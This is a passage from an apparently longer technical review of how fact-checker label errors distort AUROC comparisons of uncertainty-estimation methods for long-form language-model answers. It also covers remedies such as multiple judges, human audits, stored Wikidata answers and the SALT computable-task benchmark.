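Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) derive an equivalent result for whole answers in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They call *u* the "true negative rate" and 1 − *v* the "true positive rate", but the true negative rate is usually the share of incorrect answers that the checker rejects, and the true positive rate is usually the share of correct answers that it accepts. When incorrect claims are rare, putting the usual rates into the formula makes the labels look much better than they are.

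If half the claims are incorrect and the fact-checker mislabels a share *p* of each class, *u* is 1 − *p* and *v* is *p*. The formula becomes *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*, the version in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025). It agrees with a theorem in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, where the expected shift from *e* random errors among *N* labels is (*e*/*N*)|2*A* − 1|. Better methods therefore lose more. With 10% errors, a perfect method drops from 1.0 to 0.90, while a method at 0.60 drops to 0.58.

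Both results assume equal numbers of correct and incorrect claims, which is rare in long answers. The next table keeps the label error rate at 10% in each class and varies only the share of incorrect claims.

| False claims | *u* − *v* | True AUROC of 0.80 becomes | True AUROC of 0.75 becomes | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.040 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.037 |
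| 10% | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.024 |
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.016 |

The 10% row is the example from the section on audits, in which the fact-checker is 90% accurate but half of the claims it labels "incorrect" are actually correct. Even a perfect uncertainty method would score only 0.74 against this fact-checker's labels.

When false claims are rare, wrongly rejecting true claims lowers AUROC far more than wrongly accepting the same number of false ones. For example, a method might have a true AUROC of 0.80 on 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. If the fact-checker mislabels 50 claims, its labels are 95% accurate whichever kind of error it makes. If it rejects 50 true claims, a third of its "incorrect" labels are wrong and AUROC falls to 0.70. If it accepts 50 false claims instead, only about 5% of its "correct" labels are wrong and AUROC falls to 0.78.

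The same rate of label errors can lower scores by different amounts on different question sets. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that about 40% of claims are incorrect in biographies by small models, compared with about 13% in LongFact answers. If 10% of correct claims and 10% of incorrect claims were mislabeled, a method with a true AUROC of 0.80 on both sets would score 0.74 on the biographies and 0.67 on LongFact. A measured lead of 0.13 on the biographies would shrink to 0.09 on LongFact even if the true lead were the same. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement's average lead over stated confidence fell from 0.13 to 0.07 between these sets, so label errors could explain a good part of the drop. They are less likely to explain the WildHallucinations results, where stated confidence overtook agreement for two large models, because errors unrelated to the score don't change the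 expected order of methods.

Label errors also distort measured calibration. If 10% of claims are false and the fact-checker mislabels 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it labels 18% of all claims as false. A perfectly calibrated method has an average uncertainty of 0.10 on these claims, so its measured expected calibration error is at least 0.08, and it looks overconfident. Adjusting its scores to fit these labels would make them miscalibrated.

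### When chance reverses the order

As long as *u* is larger than *v*, the formula keeps the methods' average scores in their true order. Sampling error can still reverse that order, more easily when the gaps between scores are smaller.

Suppose two methods have true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75, and the test has 1,000 independent claims, 100 of them false. Suppose the two AUROC estimates also have a correlation of 0.5, because some claims are hard for both methods. By the usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC, the weaker method would score higher in about 4% of such tests with perfect labels. If 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false claims were mislabeled, it would score higher in about 15%. Reducing that to 4% would take about three times as many claims. Claims from the same answer aren't independent, so real tests are less reliable than this, with or without label errors.

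This kind of reversal may not recur in another sample, and a larger test set makes it less likely. But more data doesn't help if the label errors favour one of the methods.

### Errors that depend on the score

*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* also gives a worst-case limit. In a balanced set, *e* errors among *N* labels can shift AUROC by at most 2*e*/*N*, so ten errors in 1,000 labels can shift it by up to 0.02. This limit doesn't hold for unbalanced sets. If only 100 of the 1,000 claims are false and the true AUROC is 0.80, mislabeling the ten true claims with the lowest uncertainty as false lowers AUROC to 0.73, while mislabeling the ten with the highest uncertainty raises it to 0.83.

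Obscure facts can have a similar effect without anyone placing errors deliberately. A model has seen little text about an obscure fact, so a method may give a true claim about it a high uncertainty score. The fact-checker may find no evidence for the same claim and reject it. Such label errors are score-dependent, meaning that among true claims, those with high scores are more likely to get the wrong label.

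Suppose an evaluation has 70 true claims about ordinary facts, 10 true claims about obscure facts and 20 false claims. The fact-checker labels every obscure claim as incorrect and makes no other mistakes. Method 1 tends to give obscure claims high uncertainty, whether or not they are true. Method 2 treats the 10 true obscure claims like any other true claim.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
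| False claim scores above ordinary true claim | 80% of pairs | 78% of pairs |
| False claim scores above obscure true claim | 50% of pairs | 78% of pairs |
| Obscure true claim scores above ordinary true claim | 80% of pairs | 50% of pairs |
| True AUROC | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| AUROC on the fact-checker's labels | 0.80 | 0.69 |

The true AUROC compares each of the 20 false claims with 70 ordinary true claims and 10 obscure ones. Method 1 ranks 80% of the 1,400 ordinary pairs correctly but only half of the 200 obscure pairs, so its true AUROC is 0.76. The fact-checker labels the obscure claims incorrect, which leaves 30 "incorrect" claims and 70 correct ones. Judged by these labels, Method 1 ranks 80% of all 2,100 pairs correctly, and its AUROC rises to 0.80 because it is no longer penalized for confusing obscure true claims with false ones. Method 2 has the higher true AUROC, but it scores 0.11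 lower than Method 1 on the fact-checker's labels.

The ten label errors are the same for both methods, but they depend on the scores only for Method 1. Method 2 gives obscure claims the same spread of scores as ordinary ones, so the earlier formula fits it exactly: 0.5 + 0.28 × 2/3 = 0.69. For Method 1, the formula predicts 0.67, well below the measured 0.80. An audit that reports only how many labels are wrong can't reveal this dependence because it doesn't include the scores.

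In this example, adding obscure claims makes the measured comparison less accurate. With none, Method 1's true and measured leads are both 0.02. With five, the two methods are truly tied, but Method 1 has a measured lead of 0.08. With ten, Method 1 is truly behind, but its measured lead grows to 0.11.

Score-dependent errors can also lower AUROC if the fact-checker tends to reject true claims with low uncertainty scores or accept false claims with high ones. For example, it might search for the wrong person and reject a true claim about a celebrity because the claim has lost its context, even though the model's uncertainty was low when generating the original sentence.

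Santilli and colleagues conclude that if a checker tends to mistakenly accept answers with low uncertainty and mistakenly reject those with high uncertainty, measured AUROC will be higher than true AUROC. Their derivation supports a slightly weaker claim, that measured AUROC will be higher than it would be with the same number of errors unrelated to the score. Unrelated errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so measured AUROC can still be lower than true AUROC. A method can therefore benefit from score-dependent errors even if its AUROC is lower on automatic labels than on human ones.

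Ielanskyi and colleagues also have a formula for errors that fall on particular answers, but it assumes that a mislabelled answer and a correctly labelled answer of the same true class are equally likely to have the higher score. Under that assumption, Method 1 in the example would rank obscure true claims above ordinary ones half the time instead of 80% of the time, and its AUROC would be 0.70 instead of 0.80. The team checked the formula on synthetic random data, which may not contain this dependence between scores and label errors.

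### Evidence from short answers

Answer length is the best-documented factor that affects both label errors and uncertainty scores. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods on questions that models had to answer in one brief sentence, using four datasets and four models. They judged the same answers with seven correctness functions, which automatically compare an answer with a reference. Changing only the correctness function changed the ranking of the methods.

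ROUGE-L, a widely used correctness function, can mislabel a correct answer because of its length. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference have in common. The usual version combines the share of the reference that the answer covers with the share of the answer that matches. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1.0, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29 because five of its six words don't match. With the common cut-off of 0.5, this correct answer is labeled "incorrect".

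Multiplying token probabilities also gives longer answers higher uncertainty scores. The longer answer about Paris is therefore likely to get both a wrong label and a high uncertainty score, which counts as a success in the evaluation. In the experiment, using an answer's length as its uncertainty score was competitive when answers were labeled by functions that compare words or text embeddings, but it came last when language models judged the answers.

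To check which labels were reliable, four people judged each of 450 answers, 150 from each of three datasets. The language-model judges agreed with people best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that ignores the length of the answer. Both also ranked the uncertainty methods more consistently than the other functions, some of which agreed with people no better than chance when the cut-off was badly chosen. However, this version of ROUGE-L gives full marks to a model that lists several answers, as long as the right one is among them.

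Claim-level fact-checkers don't use ROUGE-L, but length could still affect them. A claim with four details needs evidence for all four, so a search is more likely to leave one unsupported even when the whole claim is true. If longer claims are wrongly rejected more often, a method that multiplies probabilities will look better than it is, because it also tends to give longer claims higher uncertainty. Missing context could plausibly have a similar effect for agreement methods, since a claim that is hard to check may also be hard to match with the model's other answers, which would raise its uncertainty.

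Uncertainty methods that are trained on labels can learn a checker's errors more directly. Santilli and colleagues trained small classifiers on a model's internal activations, using labels from either a language-model judge or ROUGE-L. Their relative performance varied greatly with the function used to test them. A claim-level classifier trained on a fact-checker's labels could likewise learn to reject obscure facts as the fact-checker does, and then score well on a test labelled by the same fact-checker.

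Ielanskyi and colleagues tested how far someone could raise a method's ranking by exploiting the choice of correctness function. For each of 14 methods, they looked for the function and settings that improved its ranking most, then counted how often the method reached the top three. As a reference, they used an average over several language-model judges.

| Method | Top three with the reference labels | Top three with the most favourable labels |
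|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Log-probability of the answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 25.0% | 37.5% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods improved, and even answer length reached the top three more than half the time. This is an upper limit on the distortion, because the search optimized for each method separately. But a researcher who tries several correctness functions and reports the result they like best is doing a milder version of this.

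Some of the disagreement came from software rather than from judgments about meaning. The standard code for BLEU, another function based on matching words, returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. Many reference answers in these datasets have only one or two words, so a perfect match can be labeled "incorrect". Someone evaluating claim-level estimates can catch similar faults by running a few hand-written claims with obvious labels through the fact-checker.

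A method's score also depends on which language model and prompt are used as the judge. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that AUROC estimated from a single judge had a standard deviation of up to 0.04 across judges and prompts in some tests, which is as large as many published differences between methods. But all the methods are scored against the same labels, so a strict or lenient judge may shift their scores in the same direction, and the difference between two methods may vary less than either score.

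*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added artificial noise to correctness scores and found that the ranking of six methods became unstable as the noise increased. The paper describes this noise as unbiased and suggests that real errors, which can favour particular methods, would do more harm. But the noise flips borderline answers between correct and incorrect more easily than clear ones. If borderline answers also tend to have unusual uncertainty scores, the flips partly depend on those scores, and the simulation may not test purely random error.

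In the same paper's reanalysis of one model's answers to questions about short passages, an agreement method could rank first or last depending on the similarity score required for an answer to count as correct. The original study had set this cut-off at 0.7 by hand. Claim-level fact-checkers that return "supported" or "not supported" have a similar but less visible cut-off, because their prompts determine how much evidence is enough.

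### When the judge and the method share a model

A fact-checker is more likely to repeat the tested model's errors if it uses the same model or one from the same family. The risk is greatest for methods that prompt the tested model to judge whether a claim is true, because they rely on the same learned information as the fact-checker.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false, and 40 of the false ones are myths that every model in the family treats as true. One method, a self-check, prompts the model about each claim. A second method uses token probabilities and detects myths at least as well as it detects other errors.

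| | Self-check | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Other false claim scores above true claim | 78% of pairs | 72% of pairs |
| Myth scores above true claim | 38% of pairs | 72% of pairs |
| Other false claim scores above myth | 88% of pairs | 50% of pairs |
| True AUROC | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| AUROC if the judge accepts every myth | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Here the judge accepts false claims instead of rejecting true ones, but this still reverses the order of the methods. The judge labels the errors that the self-check misses as true, so the self-check's low uncertainty about them raises its score.

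Santilli and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they recommend language-model judges, but expect it to be limited because the judges rarely make mistakes. However, their judges had a reference answer to every question, while a claim-level fact-checker has to find its own evidence. Shared mistakes could be much more common when judges accept a third or more of unsupported claims, as in the audit by Zheng and colleagues.

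A related problem, which Liu and colleagues mention, is that language models can rate answers more highly when they or similar models wrote them. This bias mostly affects comparisons between the models that wrote the answers. It changes the order of uncertainty methods only if the extra claims the judge accepts because of it have unusually high or low scores under one of the methods. This is quite possible for agreement methods, because a false claim that a model repeats in every sample gets low uncertainty, and the same model may be especially likely to accept that claim when judging. This could partly explain why Bouchard and colleagues' best entailment score had a higher AUROC on biographies by Gemini-2.5-Flash, which was also their judge, than on those by GPT-4o. The difference may be genuine, since the judge had Wikipedia text to work from, but it would be more convincing with a judge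 from another company.

### Human and automatic labels on the same claims

The studies by Santilli et al., Ielanskyi et al. and Liu et al. concern short answers or whole responses. They show that label errors can reorder methods, but not how often this happens with claims from long text.

Fadeeva and colleagues compared human and FactScore labels on about 100 of Vicuna 13b's claims, which provides a small direct test. The last column below shows what the formula predicts if FactScore's errors are unrelated to the scores. The prediction assumes the human labels are correct and uses the error rates implied by the audit, which make *u* about 0.63 and *v* about 0.17.

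| Method | Human labels | FactScore labels | Predicted for unrelated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether the claim is true | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Product of probabilities | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Perplexity | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

CCP ranks first and perplexity last with both human and FactScore labels, so label errors didn't change the winner in this sample. They did remove the little evidence for ranking the three methods in between, which are separated by 0.01 on human labels and tied to two decimal places on FactScore's.

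The scores on FactScore's labels are higher than they would be if FactScore's errors were unrelated to uncertainty. CCP scores slightly above 0.73, the formula's maximum for a method that matches the human labels perfectly. On average, FactScore's disagreements with the annotators seem to occur on claims where they lower CCP's score only a little.

The published examples of disagreements fit this pattern. CCP gave high uncertainty scores (1.0 and 0.716) to two claims that only FactScore rejected, and low scores (0.001, 0.141 and 0.185) to three that only the annotators rejected. In each case, CCP's score fits FactScore's label better than the human one. But Fadeeva and colleagues chose these five examples from more than 20 disagreements in the sample to illustrate the errors.

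Annotator mistakes may explain some of the pattern, as with the claim that Carl Sagan was a prolific writer. When the annotators are wrong and FactScore is right, a good uncertainty method's scores will agree with FactScore, so FactScore's errors will wrongly appear to depend on those scores.

The difference could also be due to chance. If FactScore's errors had fallen at random within each class, CCP's AUROC would have varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.05, by a rough estimate. The measured value is about two standard deviations above the prediction, which is suggestive at best. The other four methods also scored above their predictions, but they were evaluated on the same claims and labels, so their results aren't separate confirmation.

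CCP's AUROC also depended on which claims were scored. It was 0.66 on all 3,617 of Vicuna 13b's claims, with labels from FactScore, and 0.74 on the hand-checked sample. That gap is twice as large as the one between human and automatic labels, and a value from one set of claims can't be used to correct a value from the other.

CCP came first on FactScore and also on four human-labelled sets of claims in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Its lead over the next-best method was 0.05 for the Russian model and one of the two models tested in Arabic, but only 0.01 for the Chinese model and for GPT-4 in Arabic. The other methods ranked differently from set to set. Asking the model whether a claim is true came second in Chinese, at 0.63, but was at chance level on GPT-4's Arabic biographies. These sets differ in language, model and questions as well as labels, so they can't show how FactScore's labels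 would have changed the order.

The English sample has about 30 incorrect claims, so the 95% interval for CCP's AUROC on human labels runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.89. With so few incorrect claims, a difference of 0.09 between two methods is hard to establish, and a difference of 0.01 is much too small to detect. The test supports CCP's lead on biographies of famous people but doesn't settle the order of the other four methods. It also can't show how FactScore's errors would affect agreement methods, because those use extra answers and none of the five tested methods does.

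## Reducing the effect of label errors

When having people check every claim is too expensive, an evaluator can reduce the effect of wrong labels by discarding doubtful ones, using several judges, correcting the scores from a small human-checked sample, or choosing questions whose answers are already known. These remedies address different errors, and only some can change which uncertainty method ranks first.

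### Keeping answers on which two judges agree

Dentan and colleagues built their MUCH dataset by discarding doubtful labels. They took about 200 questions each in English, French, Spanish and German from Mu-SHROOM, a test set that links every question to a Wikipedia page containing the answer. Four small models answered each question twice, with more randomness the second time, which produced 6,448 answers and 34,145 claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then each labelled every claim correct or incorrect, using as evidence the Wikipedia page's summary box and the three passages most similar to the question.

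An answer stayed in the dataset only if the judges agreed on all its claims. This rule removed 1,568 answers and technical faults removed seven more, leaving 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims. Labelling cost about $50, while human annotators would have needed about 100 hours.

The filter removed claims that people find difficult. Two annotators labelled random samples from before and after filtering, and the kappa between them rose from 0.797 to 0.922. After filtering, the automatic labels agreed well with each annotator's, with kappas of 0.821 and 0.848, but less well than the annotators agreed with each other. If about 30% of claims are incorrect, these kappas correspond to each annotator disagreeing with 6% to 8% of the automatic labels and about 3% of the other annotator's. The paper doesn't report a human check of the automatic labels before filtering, so it is unknown how much filtering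 improved their accuracy.

Many of the remaining disagreements concerned facts missing from the Wikipedia page. Agreement between judges does little to prevent label errors in these cases, because two models given the same incomplete passages will tend to mark the same true claim as incorrect. The team also instructed the judges to mark unverifiable claims as incorrect. It had dropped an earlier neutral label because the judges rarely used it and it caused most of the disagreements.

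The filter's main disadvantage is that it tends to remove long answers, because more claims give the judges more chances to disagree. Calculated from the totals, the removed answers averaged about 8.5 claims, against 4.26 for the remaining ones. The paper gives 5.30 for the removed answers, but that is the average for all answers before filtering. If the judges disagree on 3% of claims, and disagreements are independent across claims, the filter keeps 89% of answers with four claims but only 47% of those with 25.

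The actual disagreement rate in MUCH was higher. The kappa of 0.753 between the judges implies that they disagreed on 10% to 12% of claims. At 10%, if disagreements were independent, only 7% of answers with 25 claims would have none and pass the filter. The disagreements seem to cluster in certain answers, since three-quarters of MUCH's answers passed. But MUCH's answers are very short because the prompt asked for concise ones, and the filter would still remove much of a set of full-length biographies.

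Filtering also changed each model's share of the answers. The four models each wrote a quarter of the original answers, but filtering kept about 84% of Gemma 3 4B's, compared with 69% of Llama 3.1 8B's. Gemma was the least accurate of the four, with at least one error in 76.9% of its remaining answers.

Discarding whole answers also wastes claims that the judges agreed on. The judges disagreed on 10% to 12% of claims, or about 3,500 to 4,100, but the filter removed 13,394, so they had agreed on roughly 70% of the claims it removed. An evaluator could drop only the disputed claims or, better, have a person settle them. Settling them would have taken 10 to 12 hours at the annotators' speed of 350 claims an hour.

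On the filtered data, CCP had the highest AUROC of five token-probability methods.

| Method | AUROC | Computing time, as a share of the time to generate the answers |
|---|---|---|
| CCP | 0.772 | 124% |
| SAR, which gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning | 0.746 | 22.4% |
| Token entropy | 0.737 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.732 | 0.5% |
| Probability of the chosen token | 0.732 | 0.5% |

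CCP detected 48% of the incorrect claims at a 10% false-alarm rate. At a threshold where 80% of its flags were right, it detected only 23.5%. Dentan and colleagues report no AUROC for the unfiltered answers, so the filter's effect on the scores and the ranking is unclear. Claims on which two judges disagree are probably also hard for uncertainty methods, so removing them would make the test easier. Studies that use such a filter should report results with and without it.

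### Averaging AUROC over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose a method that keeps every answer. Several judges, which use different models and prompts, label the same answers. The evaluator computes an AUROC from each judge's labels, using the same uncertainty scores each time, and averages the AUROCs.

Using four judges instead of one roughly halved the standard deviation of the result, which was as high as 0.04 with one judge. Using more than about ten judge calls helped little further. Both results are expected if the judges vary independently, because the standard deviation then falls with the square root of their number. The experiment used short answers to questions, but the same reasoning applies to claims.

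Adding judges is inexpensive if the evaluator has saved the evidence. MUCH's two sets of labels cost less than a tenth of a cent per claim for each judge, so using four judges would have cost about $100. It would cost more if the judges had to read whole web pages.

Averaging AUROC across judges makes the result less dependent on the choice of judge, but it doesn't remove the effect of wrong labels. If every judge's errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, the average will also be closer to 0.5. Taking a majority vote on each claim and computing one AUROC from the winning labels can reduce this effect, because the vote corrects mistakes that only one judge makes. Ielanskyi and colleagues point out that the two calculations aren't equivalent.

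Suppose 10% of claims are false and a method's true AUROC is 0.80. Three judges each mislabel 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, and their errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores.

| | Judges err independently | All judges share half of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three AUROCs | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| AUROC from the majority labels | 0.74 | 0.69 |

If the judges' errors are independent, the majority label is wrong for 2.8% of claims. If the judges share half their errors, it is wrong for about 5.8%. If they share all their errors, voting does no better than averaging.

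Judges can all make the same mistake, as Ielanskyi and colleagues found in an experiment with COLLIE. In this set of tasks, a model must write text that meets stated constraints, and a program can check whether it did. The judges compared each text with a reference that also met the constraints, but many didn't allow for the fact that two texts can meet the same constraints with entirely different content. Only the largest models, given a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of uncertainty methods that correlated with the ranking based on the program's checks. Adding more judges with the same unsuitable prompt wouldn't have solved the problem.

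Fact-checkers have a similar weakness when all the judges read the same search results. Using models from different companies helps with errors of judgment, but reducing errors caused by missing evidence requires giving the judges different sources, such as Wikipedia passages for one and web pages for another.

The AUROC under each judge is worth publishing alongside the average. If one method scores highest under every judge, its lead doesn't depend on which of these judges the evaluator chose. When the best method varies by judge, the claims on which the judges disagree may explain why. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected such disagreements by hand and suggest excluding questions that turn out to be faulty.

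### Correcting the score from a human-checked sample

An evaluator needs some human labels to detect errors that all the judges share. Suppose a fact-checker has labelled 1,800 of 10,000 claims incorrect and the other 8,200 correct. People check 150 claims from each group and find 75 incorrect claims in the first sample and two in the second. In the notation of the previous section, *u* is 0.50 and *v* is about 0.013.

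If the label errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, the evaluator can invert the formula from that section:

$$\text{corrected AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{\text{observed AUROC} - 0.5}{u - v}$$

An observed AUROC of 0.65 becomes 0.81 after correction. But with only 150 checks, *u* could plausibly be from 0.42 to 0.58, so the corrected value could be from 0.76 to 0.87. Sampling error in the observed AUROC, which the correction also roughly doubles, widens this range further.

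MUCH is an easier case because its labels are more accurate. If 7% of its correct claims and 7% of its incorrect ones are mislabeled, CCP's measured AUROC of 0.772 corresponds to a true AUROC of about 0.84.

This correction never changes the order of methods tested on the same claims. It is useful for comparing results on question sets with different label error rates, but it can't help an evaluator who suspects that the errors favour one method.

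#### Testing whether errors depend on the score

The evaluator can also use the audit sample to check whether the formula applies. This check takes the claims that people judged true and pairs each one the fact-checker rejected with each one it accepted. If the fact-checker's errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores, the share of pairs in which the rejected claim has the higher score should be close to 0.5. The example has 75 rejected true claims and 148 accepted ones, so a share between about 0.42 and 0.58 could be due to chance.

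Each method needs a separate test, because label errors can depend on one method's scores and not on another's. The false claims need the same test, but two false claims labelled correct are far too few for it. Finding more would require a larger sample of claims labelled correct.

The earlier example with obscure facts shows what can happen without this test. The fact-checker rejected every true claim about an obscure fact, so *u* was 2/3 and *v* was 0.

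| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the fact-checker's labels | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| After inverting the formula | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| True AUROC | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Rejected true claim scores above accepted true claim | 80% of pairs | 50% of pairs |

The formula works for Method 2 but makes Method 1's result much worse. The warning sign is Method 1's value in the last row, which is far from 50%.

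#### When errors do depend on the score

One solution is to compute AUROC from the human labels alone, with weights that restore the original mix of claims. In the sample of 300, each claim the fact-checker labelled incorrect represents 12 claims in the full set, and each claim it labelled correct represents about 55. The weight of a pair is the product of its two claims' weights. This method requires no assumption about the fact-checker's errors, but it uses only 300 claims. The two false claims that the fact-checker accepted also strongly affect the result, because each has more than four times the weight of a false claim it caught.

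A prediction-powered estimate also uses the other 9,700 claims. The evaluator first computes AUROC on the whole set with automatic labels, then computes it twice on the audit sample, once with human labels and once with automatic ones, using the same weights. The evaluator then subtracts the audit sample's automatic-label AUROC from its human-label AUROC and adds the difference to the result for the whole set.

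In the example with obscure facts, a representative audit would show, on average, that the automatic labels make Method 1's AUROC 0.04 too high and Method 2's 0.09 too low. The corrected values would be 0.76 and 0.78, which puts Method 2 ahead. Correcting the automatic results this way is more precise than using the human labels alone if the human and automatic results tend to rise and fall together across samples. It can be less precise if the automatic labels are very poor.

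An audit of 300 claims typically has a standard error of 0.03 or more, so it can reveal a false lead of 0.11 but can't show whether Method 2 is really ahead by 0.02. The evaluator can get a confidence interval for the difference by resampling whole answers and repeating the entire correction each time, including the comparison with human labels.

At the speed of Dentan and colleagues' annotators, two people could label 300 claims in less than an hour each, though biographies that require web searches would take much longer. The MUCH team has already published human labels for about 870 claims, along with the scores of all five methods, so anyone can compute the methods' AUROCs on human labels. These claims come from the filtered answers, so they can't be used to measure the filter's effect.

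### Asking for facts with stored answers

*UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes free text easier to label by listing in the prompt the facts an answer should include. In one example, the model has to write a paragraph about the film *V for Vendetta* that gives its length, original language, production designer, producer, distribution format and awards. The reference answers come from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

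The benchmark has 3,932 of these questions, covering a total of 1,066 people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. For each kind of subject, the researchers kept the properties that occur most often in Wikidata. They then removed unsuitable ones by hand, such as a film's identification number in another database.

The procedure still uses a judge, GPT-4o, but its task is much easier because it only compares each paragraph with the stored answers. A human check of 100 samples found that GPT-4o made errors in 5% of cases. It sometimes accepted a partly correct answer that also contained something false, or a long number that was only close to the right one. Checking 100 answers cost $0.46, or about $18 per model for the whole benchmark.

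The stored answers also prevent the score-dependent errors caused by failed searches for obscure people, because the judge receives the answer no matter how well known the person is.

Wrong answers are common enough for a useful test. Across the ten tested models, 49% to 77% of the requested facts on which a model expressed no uncertainty were correct. If 40% of claims are incorrect and 5% of the claims in each class are mislabeled, a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as about 0.77, provided the label errors are unrelated to the scores.

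Some true claims will still get the wrong label because Wikidata is incomplete. It lists the distribution format of *V for Vendetta* as "video on demand", so a correct claim that the film was released on DVD would be labeled false. Facts with a single value, such as a date of birth, are less prone to this error than lists of awards or formats. The rest of the model's paragraph has no labels, so an invented plot twist would not affect the result.

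Yang and colleagues designed the benchmark to test whether models express doubt in words. They asked each model every short question five times and treated a fact as unknown to the model if all five answers were wrong. When writing paragraphs, no model expressed uncertainty about more than 6% of its unknown facts, even when instructed to. AUROC isn't suited to these yes-or-no expressions of doubt, but the researchers say others can use the benchmark to evaluate numerical scores.

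To do that, an evaluator would find the claim that states each requested fact, compute the claim's uncertainty score and use GPT-4o's verdict as the label. The instructions need to change first, because GPT-4o must currently mark a fact as wrong if the paragraph doesn't mention it, and an omitted fact has no words to score. The evaluator should count omissions separately and leave them out of the AUROC.

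### Tasks with one computable answer

No judge is necessary if a program can compute the only right answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* presents SALT, a benchmark with six main tasks of this kind:

- multiplying matrices
- computing a Kronecker product, which multiplies every number in one matrix by every number in another
- predicting the output of a Python program
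- deriving truth values from logical formulas
- replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner
- listing all the words of a given type in a passage, in order

A program generates the questions, so evaluators can make new ones that no model has seen in training. The model puts its final answer between markers, and the program splits that answer into small units and compares each with the corresponding unit of the correct answer. The tasks have 1,748 questions with 54,797 units in total. More than half the units come from the DNA task, so the researchers compute each metric for each task and then average across tasks.

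The evaluation covered more than 50 models. Scores based on token probabilities ranked units significantly better than the models' stated confidence did. The sum of the log-probabilities, which gives the same order as the product of the probabilities, ranked them best. This is good evidence for that simple baseline because a fact-checker's errors can't explain the result.

With exact labels, the researchers could also study how errors spread within an answer. They changed earlier letters in the models' DNA answers, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and had the models generate a later letter again. The correct later letter depends only on the question, so these changes didn't affect it, but models did worse after wrong letters and better after corrected ones. On average, introducing errors hurt performance two to seven times as much as correcting them helped. If factual claims behave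 similarly, this is another reason to treat whole answers, not single claims, as the independent observations.

The matching rule can still be too strict. SALT compares units by position, so leaving out one item can make every later item count as wrong. If the right list is "red blue green" and the model writes "blue green", both words count as incorrect although both are in the passage. This lowers the score of a method that gives them low uncertainty.

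When the researchers allowed for such gaps, measured accuracy rose, especially on the logic task. They prefer the strict rule because a correct number in the wrong cell of a matrix is still an error. Reporting results under both rules would be sensible for lists of words.

The larger problem is that SALT's tasks involve little factual recall. The researchers checked whether token-probability scores rank in a similar order on two other benchmarks. With AIME, a mathematics competition, the rank correlation was 0.68 when they scored whole lines of SALT's answers, and it was weaker for the smallest units. With MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the rankings agreed only weakly. MMLU-Pro relies more on factual knowledge, so SALT is probably a poor guide to the best method for biographies. SALT also has no results for agreement methods.

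By contrast, the models rank in much the same order of accuracy on SALT and MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.84. Two benchmarks can therefore give similar rankings of models by accuracy but different rankings of uncertainty scores. After adding programming problems and constrained writing to the usual questions, Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that the best method depends on the type of task.

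SALT can also help with factual evaluations. Because its labels are exact, an evaluator can deliberately add errors at the rates found in an audit and see how the scores change. For instance, the evaluator could mark 10% of the correct units as incorrect, first at random and then mainly among units with high uncertainty. The evaluator could then apply the planned correction to these labels and check whether it recovers the original order.

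### Choosing a remedy

The first decision is what the evaluation has to show. These steps start with the tests that take the least effort and add human work where the purpose requires it.

1. **Test the code on computable tasks.** This costs only the computing time and can reveal reversed scores or faulty matching between tokens and units. A poor result isn't enough to reject a method meant for factual text.
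2. **Use stored answers if the questions are flexible.** This is the best inexpensive choice for comparing methods on factual recall. Properties with a single value give the most reliable labels.
3. **Use several judges if the text has to be free-form.** Save the evidence, choose at least three judges from different companies, and publish the AUROC for each judge as well as the one from the majority labels. Without a human check, a small lead should count as unresolved even if all the judges agree on it.
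4. **Audit before settling disputes.** If people can check only a few hundred claims, they should check a random sample from each label class, including claims on which all the judges agree. Checking only disputed claims would miss the errors that the judges share.
5. **Choose the correction after testing the errors.** Invert the formula only if the errors appear unrelated to every method's scores. Otherwise, use the weighted or prediction-powered estimate.
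6. **Spend any remaining human time on disputed claims.** This improves the labels without removing long answers.

Steps 4 and 6 can be affordable even for a fairly large test. Suppose two judges disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 biography claims, and people label all 1,000 plus a random 300 of the other 9,000. At the 10 to 15 cents per claim that Min and colleagues paid, this costs $130 to $195 per annotator. In a weighted estimate, each disputed claim has a weight of 1 and each of the 300 others a weight of 30.

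Agreement filtering suits datasets that other researchers will reuse best, because those researchers may not have the time or money to check the labels. Even then, marking disputed claims is better than deleting the answers that contain them, because each user can then decide what to include.
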